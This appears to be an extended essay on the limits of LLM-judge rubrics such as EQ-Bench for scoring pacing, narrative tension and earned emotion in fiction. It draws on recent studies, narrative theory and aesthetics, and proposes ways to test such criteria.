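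The high anchor only describes suspense, but a slow passage can also let a death sink in or make the reader share a character's boredom. A judge following this anchor would mark those passages down. If the anchor accepted any purpose, the judge would have to decide what counts as one. The rubric could at least require the judge to quote the beginning and end of the slowest passage and say what it is for. A person could then check the reasoning, even if the score remained a matter of taste.

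### How post-training evens out a story

Some aspects of a story's rhythm can be measured without a judge. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this to find out where the flatness of AI fiction comes from. They cut off human stories at four points and had four versions of an open model, OLMo 32B, write the rest. One was the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The others came from three successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Most of the stories (3,023) were from *The New Yorker*.

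Li and colleagues used another model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences about similar things get similar numbers. The distance between two neighbouring sentences is then the size of the jump in topic. Their measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation,

CV = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

If four jumps measure 1, 1, 1 and 3, the CV is 0.58. If all four measure 1.5, the total distance is the same but the CV is 0. A high CV means the story stays with a subject for a while and then leaps to another.

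For *The New Yorker*'s stories, the human endings had an average CV of 0.104. The base model's were 8% lower, and the fully trained model's were 22% lower, at 0.081. The trained model's stories moved in more equal steps but not more slowly, since their average jump was slightly larger than the human one.

The range is more informative than the average. The middle 90% of the human endings ran from 0.063 to 0.162, and the trained model's from 0.056 to 0.108. People wrote plenty of even stories too, but the trained model had almost stopped writing uneven ones.

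Post-training explains only part of this. When the base model wrote the last 60% of a story, it was as uneven as the human authors, and post-training lowered its CV from 0.106 to 0.083. When it wrote only the last tenth, its CV was already 0.075, and it was 0.078 after post-training. The base model's figures are less dependable because its endings were often very short. Post-training also lowered the CV in three other model families, though Gemma's barely changed on *The New Yorker*'s stories.

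In the human version of one story, friends in a pub sing together and promise to take cabs home, and then the story jumps with no transition to "Election day is finally here". The trained model, starting from the same opening, keeps them in the pub planning a street dance. In Genette's terms, the person used an ellipsis and the model continued the scene. The CV was 0.25 for the human version and 0.14 for the model's.

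This measure has several problems as a pacing score. It tracks changes of topic, not time, so a ten-year gap between two sentences about the same kitchen might hardly register. It also depends only partly on sentence order. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each ending, the human CV fell by only 0.023, to about 0.081. The trained model's CV fell by just 0.005, so most of the difference between the human and trained-model endings did depend on order. But reversing the order of a story's sentences would leave its CV unchanged, because the jumps would all be the same size.

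A higher CV isn't necessarily better, either. Stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, averaged 0.110, at least as high as *The New Yorker*'s. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a snorkeller enjoys the waves until a bell calls everyone back to the boat for lunch, and the story ends with a fond memory (0.42). In the trained model's version, the snorkeller sees a shadow moving along the sand, and the tension rises steadily (0.11). Some readers would surely prefer the second, but Li and colleagues didn't ask any readers and make no claim about quality.

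The measure may be more useful for checking a model's stories as a group. Using the same rhythm for every story is a pacing problem, but no judge could see it in a single story. After post-training, model-written endings to professional, workshop and amateur stories had much more similar CVs than the human endings did.

Rubrics might make the problem worse. Li and colleagues note that the model's endings are smoother from one sentence to the next. EQ-Bench gives credit for coherence and for sentences that flow naturally, so a judge could mark down the sudden cut to election day on both criteria.

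### Does a judge need to feel the tempo?

A more basic objection to scoring pacing with a language model is that the model doesn't experience a story over time. People read a story over minutes or hours, and a passage feels slow partly because they have to get through it before anything else can happen. A language model takes in the whole story at once. It has information about the order of the words, but it doesn't have to wait for the next event. When a model judge labels the middle of a story slow, it is hard to see what experience the label could describe.

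A judge doesn't need to feel a story's tempo if it can predict what readers will report. A children's editor can tell that a chapter will bore eight-year-olds without being bored by it herself. Feeling the tempo also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study presumably felt it, but they still agreed little about individual stories.

Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested predictions of this kind on very short passages. They wrote pairs of events that last equally long, based on five known illusions about time. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. Sixty people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, said which event felt longer for the character, or which "felt longer to read and process".

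The two passages in a pair were also nearly the same length, so Genette's ratio was about the same for both. Any difference in how long they felt had to come from something that minutes per 100 words doesn't measure. People reported differences in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and perspective. For example, they chose the empty evening as longer for the character 70% of the time.

Wherever people showed an effect, the models showed one in the same direction, which supports the reply. But the models chose the expected passage more often than people did, by 17 percentage points on average. For the empty evening, they chose it 84% of the time.

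Bao and Srikumar suggest the models may be giving the majority's answer instead of answering as one person would. If 70% of readers find one passage longer than another, a judge that always gives the majority's answer will choose that passage every time. That judge could still put passages in the right order, but its answers wouldn't show that 30% of readers disagreed.

The reader's perspective matters more for pacing, but the evidence on it is more limited. People found passages longer to read when they contained an unexpected event, an unfamiliar task or a sequence that took effort to follow. They didn't reliably find tense passages longer than calm ones, or busy passages longer than empty ones, but the models tended to judge the busy passages as longer. With 60 participants, the study may have been too small to detect weaker effects.

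Some of the models' answers also depended on particular words. Bao and Srikumar rewrote the passages without words that named or evaluated the difference between them. Most effects remained, but the models' preference for the empty evening fell towards chance. A judge could make a similar mistake with a story, calling a passage slow because the narrator says the hours crawled, even if the narrator takes only one sentence to say it.

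These passages were a few sentences long. In a full story, a reader may be impatient in the ninth paragraph because of a question raised in the second, and the experiment doesn't show whether models can predict that.

### Changing the pace on purpose

A more direct test would alter a story's pace and see whether the judge's score changes, but none of these studies did this. Li and colleagues shuffled sentences to check their own measure, not a judge, and Bao and Srikumar changed what happened in a passage while keeping its length the same.

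Most ways of changing a story's pace change other things too. Padding a scene makes the story longer, and turning a scene into summary removes dialogue. A judge that gives higher scores for length or dialogue would change its score even if it ignored pacing. Reordering mostly avoids this problem because the versions can share nearly all their sentences.

A researcher could run the test with the three versions of Ada's story and others like it. Each reader should see only one version, since anyone who has read another already knows who is at the door. The judge should also grade a reworded copy in the original order, to show how much its score changes when the pace stays the same. If readers rate the three versions differently and the judge doesn't, its pacing score must be measuring something other than pacing.

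## Can a judge tell whether a reader would want to go on?

The three versions of Ada's story contain nearly the same sentences, but the reader waits for something different in each. Narrative tension is the reader's sense that something is unresolved and worth reading on for. EQ-Bench's rubric covers tension only indirectly, through general criteria such as "Overall Reader Engagement".

Several feelings can make a reader want to go on. The literary theorist Meir Sternberg distinguished suspense about what will happen from curiosity about what has already happened. Surprise comes when readers discover that they were wrong. In 1982 the psychologists William Brewer and Edward Lichtenstein traced each feeling to a way of ordering events. An author creates suspense by starting something that could end well or badly and delaying the outcome. To create curiosity, the author openly leaves out an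 earlier event. To create surprise, the author hides the omission and reveals the event later.

When Ada crosses the hall to answer the knock, the reader feels suspense. If the story opens with Joe's return, the reader is curious about where he spent three weeks. If Joe then mentions that Ada had told him to stay away, the reader is surprised. That surprise may make the reader want to go on, but it can't explain why they read that far.

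### Suspense as an expected change of mind

Three economists, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, defined two of these feelings mathematically. They imagine a reader who gives each possible answer to a question a probability and updates it as the story goes on. A moment is suspenseful if the next piece of news could change those beliefs a lot, and surprising if the latest piece just did:

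suspense = E[Σ (next belief − present belief)²]

surprise = Σ (present belief − previous belief)²

The sums run over the possible answers, and E is the average over everything that might come next.

Suppose a reader gives Joe a 0.5 chance of being alive. A fishing boat is coming in, and the next paragraph will move that belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The variance of the next belief is 0.4², or 0.16. If the next paragraph is about Ada's beans and can only move the belief to 0.55 or 0.45, the variance is 0.0025, which is 64 times smaller. (Adding the other answer, that Joe is dead, doubles both figures. Ely and colleagues' basic version then takes the square root, which cuts the ratio to eight.)

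Suspense and surprise differ when one answer is unlikely. If the reader gives Joe only a 0.1 chance of being alive and the next line will settle the matter, the variance, which measures suspense, is 0.09 either way. The surprise is 0.81 if he is alive and 0.01 if he is dead.

A single question also has a limited supply of suspense. If the probability of one answer starts at 0.5 and the story ends with a definite answer, the variances add up to 0.25 on average, however the author spreads out the news. The boat paragraph would use 64% of that total, while a story made only of steps as small as the bean paragraph's would need about 100 of them to reach an answer. Ely and colleagues assume that each extra bit of variance in one moment adds less enjoyment than the last, so the most suspenseful plot spreads the variance evenly. Its reversals become rarer but larger, and the answer comes only at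 the end.

In this model, a reader can be unsure for a long time without feeling suspense. If the reader's belief stays at 0.5 through ten scenes and nothing in them could change it, suspense is zero until the eleventh. The model treats curiosity the same way, since the question can be about the past, as in a murder mystery.

Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, tested measures of suspense on short stories that people had rated sentence by sentence. A forward-looking measure, based on how much the coming text should reduce uncertainty, matched the ratings better than a backward-looking measure of surprise. It was nearly as accurate as a human rater.

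### A hundred guesses at the ending

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension by how often a model fails to predict a story's ending, rather than by a judge's rating. Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model, makes 100 separate predictions of the ending at most of the sentence breaks between 10% and 99% of the way through the story. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the rest of the real story and answers yes or no to whether they match. The *no-rate* is the share of predictions that get a no.

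In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", for example, a married man walks a female guest home and goes up to see her apartment. The no-rate is 0.45 at 91% of the way through the story, so nearly half the predictions are still wrong.

Sui and colleagues compared short fiction from *The New Yorker* with two sets of amateur stories and stories by the ten leading models on EQ-Bench. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the stories with EQ-Bench's rubric. In the table, "late" means the last fifth of the story, and "peak kept" means how much of a local peak in the no-rate remains at the lowest of the next ten measurements.

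| Stories | EQ-Bench score | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Peak kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateurs) | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar (unselected amateurs) | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The AI stories ranked first on the rubric, with scores of 82 to 84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but last on the no-rate. Sui and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot hold tension" because they answer a question almost as soon as they raise it, while professional authors leave it partly open.

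### Does the reversal hold up?

Sui and colleagues say their measure ranks the stories correctly, which assumes that *The New Yorker*'s are better. They find it implausible that a model writing in one pass could beat authors who revise for months and editors who reject most submissions. Expert readers would probably agree, since the trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study mostly preferred human passages to those by prompted models. But the lay readers in that study didn't, and nobody asked either kind of reader to compare the stories in the table. Matching an assumed ranking therefore gives the measure little support.

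The AI stories' lead on the rubric is also uncertain. The ten models lead the magazine by 3.3 points, but the margin of error on the magazine's score is 2.8 points in one of Sui and colleagues' tables and apparently 4.3 in another. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.2, which leads by 5.7 points in a comparison limited to stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words.

One of the rubric's criteria is adherence to instructions, but the *New Yorker* stories weren't written to any. Sui and colleagues don't say what prompt, if any, the judge saw with those stories. If the judge gave them 0 for adherence and the AI stories 18, that difference alone would put the magazine 4.1 points behind, more than the whole gap. But the ten models also lead by 80.8 to 78.4 on eight criteria related to tension, which exclude adherence. A missing prompt can't explain that lead unless it lowered the scores on those criteria too.

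Qwen's training data may also include some of the magazine's stories, since they date from 1945 to 2019. Sui and colleagues report no check for this. But a model that had memorized a story should predict its ending more often, which would lower the no-rate. Any such leak would have made the measured gap between the magazine and the models smaller than the real one.

A bigger concern is that one language model is guessing what other language models wrote. Qwen may predict AI stories well because it would have ended them the same way, even if a person wouldn't see the ending coming. Underwood (2024), in *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, offers some evidence that the same passages are hard for a model and a reader to predict. He read 51 passages of about 900 words from two novels he didn't know and predicted what would follow. His success correlated with a model's at 0.41.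 But this test involved only one reader and two human-written books, so it doesn't show that a model and a reader would agree about AI stories. Part of the correlation may also come from one book being more predictable than the other.

Length matters even more. The magazine's stories average 3,365 words and the models' average 1,367, so at the 80% mark a reader has about 670 words left in a magazine story and 270 in a model's. Sui and colleagues split all the stories into four groups by length, and the gap late in the story is much smaller among the shorter stories.

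| Length in words | Late no-rate, *The New Yorker* | Late no-rate, models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 0.328 (6 stories) | 0.177 (151) | 0.151 |
| 1,070–1,789 | 0.325 (26) | 0.222 (107) | 0.103 |
| 1,789–3,125 | 0.551 (69) | 0.295 (57) | 0.256 |
| 3,125–4,977 | 0.687 (160) | 0.307 (5) | 0.380 |

About four fifths of the AI stories fall in the two shorter groups, and nearly nine tenths of *The New Yorker*'s fall in the two longer ones. If the magazine's stories had the same mix of lengths as the AI stories, their late no-rate would be about 0.37 instead of 0.607. The gap between the two sets would shrink from 0.39 to 0.16 in the late no-rate and from 0.135 to 0.03 in the mean no-rate.

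These adjusted figures are rough because they depend heavily on the six very short magazine stories. Sui and colleagues' own regression, which assumes that length has the same effect in every group, leaves a gap of about 0.10 in the mean. The models' late no-rate is also below the magazine's in all four groups. *The New Yorker*'s endings seem harder for Qwen to predict, but by much less than in the headline figures.

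### Six stories and five experts

Sui and colleagues then asked five humanities scholars to rate six AI stories for how well they kept up tension, from 1 to 5.

| Story | Mean no-rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.694 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 2.4 |

The rank correlation is 0.657 (p = 0.156), but with only six stories it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The p-value of 0.006 in the main text refers to the experts' agreement with one another, not with the no-rate.

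The story with the highest no-rate scored only 2.6, just above the middling story 4, which had the lowest no-rate. Ranking the stories by no-rate ordered four of the 15 possible pairs differently from the experts. Sui and colleagues describe those as close calls, but in two of them the no-rates differ by 0.17 and 0.24, more than the 0.135 gap between *The New Yorker* and the models.

The study also tested something narrower than the wish to read on. The rating scale described tension mostly as uncertainty about the ending, and the instructions said that a boring story could still hold tension. Even a perfect correlation would have shown that Qwen and the experts rated the same stories as predictable. The experts read no human-written fiction, so the study couldn't test the comparison with the magazine.

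Three of the experts also checked the smaller model's yes-or-no answers on 600 predicted endings. Where two experts agreed, the model gave the same answer 68.3% of the time. The model agreed least with the experts in roughly the last third of a story (kappa 0.271), although the experts agreed most with one another there (0.495).

Different instructions may explain part of this. The experts had to be strict and look for the same event. The model's prompt allowed it to accept predictions with a matching emotional arc and to reject only those that were fundamentally wrong. For one story about a lighthouse, the model accepted a predicted ending in which the narrator finds the keeper dead, though nobody dies in the real ending.

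These errors matter for Sui and colleagues' attempt to improve AI stories. They had a model first plan each story in detail, including what to withhold and when. Without a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6's story for "Love in the Limelight", the bookshop prompt from EQ-Bench, let the actor and the owner grow close over tea, and the ending became easy to guess. With a plan, the two part without admitting anything, and the owner goes back to a mistake in her ledger. Over 32 prompts, planning raised Sonnet's late no-rate from 0.137 to 0.340.

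Nobody asked readers whether they preferred the planned stories. In the six-story sample, the planned stories' no-rate was 0.020 higher than the others' when measured by the model, but 0.095 lower when Sui and colleagues estimated it from the experts' answers. The sample is too small to show that planning made stories more predictable, but this result leaves the improvement in doubt.

### Unpredictable, but does anyone care?

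Suppose Ada's story ends with her winning a prize for her beans. The no-rate would be close to 1 because nobody would predict that ending, but readers wouldn't have read on to find it out.

A high no-rate can also come from false certainty. If all 100 predictions are that Joe has drowned and then he walks in, the no-rate was 1.00 until that moment. A reader who was just as sure would have felt no suspense, though the ending would be surprising in Ely and colleagues' terms.

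Two *New Yorker* stories show how far the definitions can diverge. Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" has a mean no-rate of 0.925, but its curve is nearly flat, so the text rarely moves Qwen towards or away from the ending. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", in which a guest disappears in a flood and a dog begins to speak, averages only 0.403, but its curve keeps reversing. The no-rate puts "Poor Girl" far ahead, though a measure based on changing beliefs might well favour "The Fellow".

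Sui and colleagues accept that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient, because a story without stakes can be unpredictable and just chaotic. Ely and colleagues add a similar caveat, since their model describes a reader who already cares how things turn out. They suggest weighting the possible answers by how much each one matters. A mystery reader may badly want to know whether the hero is the murderer but, if he isn't, care much less which of two minor characters is. A person or a model would still have to supply the weights.

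Tension may not always need an unpredictable ending. In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, Xie and Riedl (2024) had 90 people compare AI stories with and without clues that the main character was about to fail. The version with clues was more suspenseful to 57.9% of them, and the version without to 10.9%. Such clues make failure easier to foresee, so they could lower the no-rate while making the story more gripping. Readers also found stories slightly more suspenseful when they learned how the character would fail beforehand than when it was explained afterwards.

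### Can a model follow the rise and fall?

The simpler approach is to ask a model how suspenseful a story is. *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated four psychology experiments with models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of the human participants. In three of the experiments, the models rated each piece of the story before seeing the next.

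Every model scored 100% at judging whether people had found passages from a James Bond novel suspenseful, but so would a judge that always answered yes, because people had rated every version above the middle of the scale. The models' suspense ratings were often far from the human ratings. In the longer stories, the models usually identified whether suspense was rising or falling, but did much worse at the points where it changed direction. They also missed passages that were tense only because of what had come before.

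Matlin and colleagues also altered stories to raise or lower the suspense, but the models' ratings hardly changed. The pacing criteria still need a similar test. The models that failed this one are old, and newer ones do better.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics*, the November 2026 study that borrowed HANNA's scales, compared several newer models with ten readers who rated the suspense after each part of a story. The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with the readers' average, and how often the two moved in the same direction from one part to the next.

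| Model | Correlation, 0–100 scale | Correlation, 1–5 scale | Same direction, 0–100 scale | Same direction, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 81.3% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.79 | 77.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 75.4% | 49.2% |

The correlations are high on both scales, but the five-point scale loses much of the movement, probably because a small rise or fall often leaves the score unchanged. Even on the 100-point scale, when GPT-5.4-mini, the model the researchers chose as their judge, scored two parts of a story less than 10 points apart, the scores were a poor guide to which part people found more suspenseful. Gaps above 20 points were much more reliable.

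Breaking the text into small pieces also helped. On E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which Matlin and colleagues also used, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.835 over 65 segments. When the researchers kept only every fourth break, the correlation fell to between 0.43 and 0.66. A judge that reads a whole story and gives one score for engagement has even less chance to follow how people's ratings change along the way.

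The ten readers saw short summaries of each part, mostly of fables, so these results apply to suspense in the plot, not in the prose. A summary can include Ada hearing a knock and opening the door, but it leaves out the 200 words set in the hall between those two events.

The researchers used the ratings to guide new stories. One model predicted how suspenseful the next part should be, GPT-5.5 wrote six versions of it, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the version closest to the target. The resulting stories followed the ups and downs of human fiction more closely when GPT-5.4-mini rated them, but human ratings of eight story openings showed no such gain. The average error for suspense was 1.10 points on a nine-point scale with guidance and 0.92 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Eight openings may be too few to show a real improvement, but the gain in GPT-5.4-mini's ratings could also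 come from using the same model to choose the stories and grade them.

### Counting who reads on

Researchers could observe what readers do instead of collecting ratings. Serial fiction sites can log how many people open the next chapter, and researchers in a laboratory can stop readers partway through a story and offer them either the rest or something else. These choices reflect the wish to go on more closely than any score does. Small differences in how often readers continue also compound over a long story. If 90% of readers continue at each of ten chapter breaks, about 35% reach the end, compared with about 60% if 95% continue at each break.

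But a cliffhanger raises the figure too. A writer can end a dull chapter with a knock at the door, and many readers will turn the page to see who it is, though they may feel cheated when they find out. Stopping readers at random points as well as at the author's chosen breaks would show whether they also wanted to go on in the middle of the chapter. Asking them afterwards whether they were glad they continued would catch some of the cliffhangers that disappointed them.

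The share of readers who continue can also rise without the story getting better. Suppose half of a serial's readers love it and continue 98% of the time at each break, while the other half are lukewarm and continue 70% of the time. At the first break, 84% go on. By the fifth, most of the lukewarm readers have left, and 92% of those remaining go on, although neither group likes the later chapters any better. Comparing stories at the same break, with readers assigned to them at random, avoids most of this problem. It doesn't account for readers who stop because their train has arrived, or who finish only because the story is short.

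### An anchor that names the question

On HANNA's engagement scale, the top score goes to a story that left the reader wishing for a sequel, and the bottom score to one the reader was glad to finish. A person can judge that from experience, but the descriptions include nothing a model judge could look for in the text.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* takes a more concrete approach. After each part of a story, a model lists the five questions a reader is most likely to have. In one example, a girl on a crowded bus offers her seat to a woman carrying a baby, and the first question is whether the woman will accept. In the human-written story, the woman protests again and the question stays open. In GPT-5.5's unguided continuation, the woman sits down at once, and the next questions are about what the narrator will do.

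A rubric could ask the judge to name the main question a reader still has at each scene break, quote the sentence that raised it, and say what a character stands to lose. A low anchor might be "At most breaks the reader has no open question, or only one whose answer would change nothing for anyone." A high anchor might be "At every break before the last, the reader has a question that matters to a character, and each scene makes one answer more or less likely without settling the question." For example, after the neighbour tells Ada to stop waiting, the judge could name the question of whether her brother Joe will come back, quote the sentence about his coat on the hook, and say that Ada stands to lose him.

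The judge would have to answer before it saw the next scene. The ending reveals which questions mattered, so a judge that had already read it might credit the first page with suspense that no reader could have felt there.

Asking for the stakes matters because a model can always produce a question. For the bus story, the list also included how the other passengers would react to the girl's insistence, and few people would read on to find that out. Even with stakes, the high anchor mainly describes suspense. A story that people read for the jokes or the narrator's voice would score lower under it, so a rubric for such stories would need to include another reason to read on.

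This anchor would at least be easy to test. A researcher could stop readers at the same breaks, ask what they most want to know and offer them the next scene. If most of them name the judge's question, and those who do continue more often than those who don't, the criterion measures part of the wish to read on. It doesn't if readers name different questions or continue just as often without naming one.

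## Can a criterion tell earned emotion from asserted emotion?

Earned emotion is feeling that a story's events and characters have justified, while asserted emotion is feeling that the story merely announces. A reader who badly wanted to know whether Joe would come home may still feel nothing when he does, even if Ada weeps at the door for a page. Yet the scene can bring that reader to tears if she hands him his coat instead.

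The idea that a writer has to earn emotion is old. In 1897 Oscar Wilde wrote from prison that a sentimentalist wants "the luxury of an emotion without paying for it". The critic I. A. Richards tried to be more exact in *Practical Criticism* (1929), a study of Cambridge students' written responses to poems whose authors he hadn't named. He called a response sentimental if it was too great for the occasion or, more broadly, if it didn't suit the situation that prompted it.

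Later philosophers have argued about what, if anything, is wrong with sentimentality. Mary Midgley held in 1979 that sentimental people misrepresent the world to indulge their feelings about it. A story might do this by giving a dying child no faults. Robert Solomon, who defended sentimentality, thought that many of its critics simply distrusted tender feelings.

Solomon's complaint matters because a criterion against sentimentality can easily become one against earnestness. An earnest story expresses feeling openly and without irony, whether or not it has earned that feeling. Richards also described the opposite fault, inhibition, in which readers are so wary of emotion that they hold it back even when a poem justifies it.

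### One sentence, three stories

Suppose Ada's story ends, "She had never been so glad to see anyone in her life." If Joe has been missing for three weeks and his coat has hung in the hall since he left, most readers will believe it. If he has been out for ten minutes buying milk, the same sentence is false or a joke. If Ada had told him to stay away, it could be a lie, or it could show a change of heart that the story hasn't yet explained.

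Whether the sentence is earned therefore depends on how it relates to the rest of the story. The justification usually comes earlier, but it can come later. A story could open with Ada crying into an old coat and explain a page later whose coat it was.

Richards's definition suggests that a story can fail to earn a feeling in two ways. It may give no cause for the feeling, or a cause that is too small or of the wrong kind. A judge has to find the cause and then decide whether the feeling is in proportion to it.

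Finding the cause of an emotion mostly requires accurate reading, which judges don't always manage. EQ-Bench's judge once justified a character's transformation by citing a lunchtime drink he had refused. It is harder to check whether the emotion is in proportion to its cause, because a story doesn't state how strongly a character ought to feel.

### "Make me cry in two sentences"

Fein and colleagues print two answers to this prompt from LitBench, their benchmark built from Reddit votes. In the answer readers preferred, a man lies in bed wishing a woman's death were a dream he could wake from. Then he tells himself not to be stupid, since he will only see her again if he never wakes up. In the other, the narrator feels a pair of arms and recognizes a scent from years ago. The arms belong to a first love, who mentions having promised to come back.

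The answers are 55 and 50 words long, so length probably didn't decide the vote. Several of EQ-Bench's criteria could have predicted the result, but at least two would probably have predicted the opposite.

| Criterion | Answer it seems to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to Instructions | The bereaved man | A death is a more obvious way to make someone cry than a reunion |
| Incongruent Ending Positivity | The bereaved man | The other answer ends happily |
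| Unsurprising or Uncreative | The bereaved man | His second sentence reverses the first |
| Unearned Transformations | Unclear | The reunion comes from nowhere, but the man also goes from a wish to thoughts of death in one step |
| Tell-Don't-Show | The reunion | It has touch and smell, while the man states his wish outright |
| Imagery and Descriptive Quality | The reunion | The man's answer has almost no physical detail |

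"Earned" would also predict the vote, but only after a fairly close reading. In his first sentence, the man hopes to wake up. In the second, that same waking keeps him from her, so the sentence gets its force from what the reader has just read. In the reunion, the reader first learns of the promise in the line where it is kept. The same line might have worked very well in a longer story that opened with the promise.

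We can't tell from one pair which of these reasons decided the vote, and an upvote doesn't mean that a reader cried. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, while many losing ones felt dry and lacked emotion. The man's answer has a twist, so readers may have voted for that.

Fein and colleagues trained a small model to find features that predict the votes, and "emotional resonance" was among the strongest. The model picked the preferred story in 61.2% of new pairs. But this label also doesn't separate stories that resonate because they earn their emotion from stories that resonate because they mention a dead wife.

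### The wording now in use

Four of the criteria in EQ-Bench's rubric come close to earned emotion, and each covers something slightly different.

"Emotionally Engaging" is about the effect on the reader, and a story that kills a puppy in its last paragraph may well have that effect without any preparation. "Tell-Don't-Show" is about how emotion is expressed, so it would count against Ada's plain statement that she was glad, even after three weeks of waiting.

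"Unearned Transformations" describes the right fault, but only for characters who change. An emotion can be unearned without any transformation, and neither the bereaved man nor the returning lover changes much. "Well-earned Lightness or Darkness" is the closest of the four labels to earned emotion, but it covers the story's tone and, like the others, comes without a definition.

The grading of GPT-4.1-mini's "Darkroom Revelations" shows that putting the word "earned" in a criterion does little to separate earned emotion from asserted emotion. The judge wrote that the chemistry between Dani and Elliot "is asserted rather than built" and that the ending reads like a thesis statement instead of an earned moment. It then gave the story 13 out of 20 for unearned transformations and 13 for well-earned lightness or darkness.

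Under the benchmark's formula, these scores mean that the story's changes were mostly unearned while its tone was mostly earned. The judge probably reversed the fault scale here, in which case the two scores agree with each other but disagree with the comments. The judge described the problem well, but its description had no clear effect on either score.

Replacing "earned" with signs that a judge can find in the text, such as restraint, physical detail or the absence of words for feelings, would not solve the problem. These signs are easy to produce even when nothing earlier in the story justifies the emotion. Suppose Ada's hand tightens on the latch when she sees Joe, and behind her the kettle begins to boil over. The passage is restrained and physical, and it names no emotion, but it would read just as well if Joe were returning from a routine errand.

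### Why a list of signs isn't enough

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, gives a general reason to expect this. He distinguished remarks about art that anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can make from those that require taste, by which he meant an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. Anyone can see that a play has a reconciliation scene in the fifth act, but it takes taste to see that the scene is moving. His examples of terms that require taste also include "sentimental" and "trite".

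Sibley agreed that these qualities depend on ordinary features, and that a good critic can often point to the ones responsible, but he claimed that no list of such features can guarantee the quality. He contrasted this with intelligence. No single ability makes a person intelligent, but being good at chess can only count in favour, and with enough such abilities nobody could deny that the person is intelligent.

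A work's aesthetic qualities can't be determined by adding up its features, because the same feature can help one work and hurt another. Pale colours and gentle curves are typical of both delicate and insipid paintings. Regular metre strengthens some poems and makes others monotonous. Restraint seems to work the same way in fiction, since it can make a widow's grief more moving or make her seem not to care.

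Sibley also considered a looser kind of rule. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something cancels it, such as fraud. If we know that nothing cancels it, we can be sure there is a contract. But even if we know that a vase has every feature typical of grace and none that usually spoils it, we still have to look at it to know whether it is graceful.

He also imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from careful observation. The man would often say the right thing, but he would be guessing, and a slight change in the object could make his calculations wrong without warning.

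An LLM judge with a list of signs may be in the same position, and this is easy to test. A researcher could leave Ada's last page unchanged and alter one early detail, so that Joe has been away for ten minutes instead of three weeks. A judge that relies on signs in the last page would give both versions the same score for earned emotion. Readers would presumably score them differently, but the researcher should have readers score both versions too.

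### What a critic's reasons do

Arnold Isenberg had questioned the use of rules in criticism ten years earlier, in "Critical Communication". *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments* (Avci, 2022) explains that Isenberg split a critical argument into three parts. The *verdict* is that a work is good, the *reason* is that it has a certain quality, and the *norm* is that any work with that quality is better for it. A rubric is essentially a list of norms. Isenberg thought that critics had no true norms and didn't need them.

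His example is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider's remark about the wavelike outline of the figures at the bottom of El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. The remark is useful because it leads people to look at this painting differently and perhaps to see what Goldscheider saw, not because wavy outlines make paintings better in general.

Isenberg wrote that no purely descriptive statement could make us say in advance that we would like a work better if it were true. Sibley called this "highly questionable", but he had much the same view of what critics do. They point at details, make comparisons, repeat themselves and gesture until the other person sees what they see.

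If this is right, the judge's comment on the darkroom story is more useful than its scores, because it gives readers something to check in the text, which the number 13 doesn't. A reader who looks for the point where the chemistry develops will find that Dani mostly just reports it.

### Marks that don't match the work

Teachers face a practical version of the problem when they grade university essays, designs, performances and other work with no single right answer. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes markers who find a piece brilliant overall although it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on each one. Many then adjust the separate marks until the total matches their overall impression.

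Sometimes a marker can name a quality that the rubric left out but that is crucial to a particular piece. Sadler calls such a criterion "emergent". Markers can't officially use it, because they have promised students to grade by the published list. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. Any rubric is therefore a sample, and some work will be good or bad in ways it doesn't cover.

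Sadler's strict test is that a set of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. A rubric for emotion made up of restraint, physical detail and no emotion words fails both parts. A great story could state its grief as openly as the bereaved man's two sentences do, though those sentences are hardly outstanding literature themselves. The detail of Ada's hand on the latch meets every criterion but may mean nothing.

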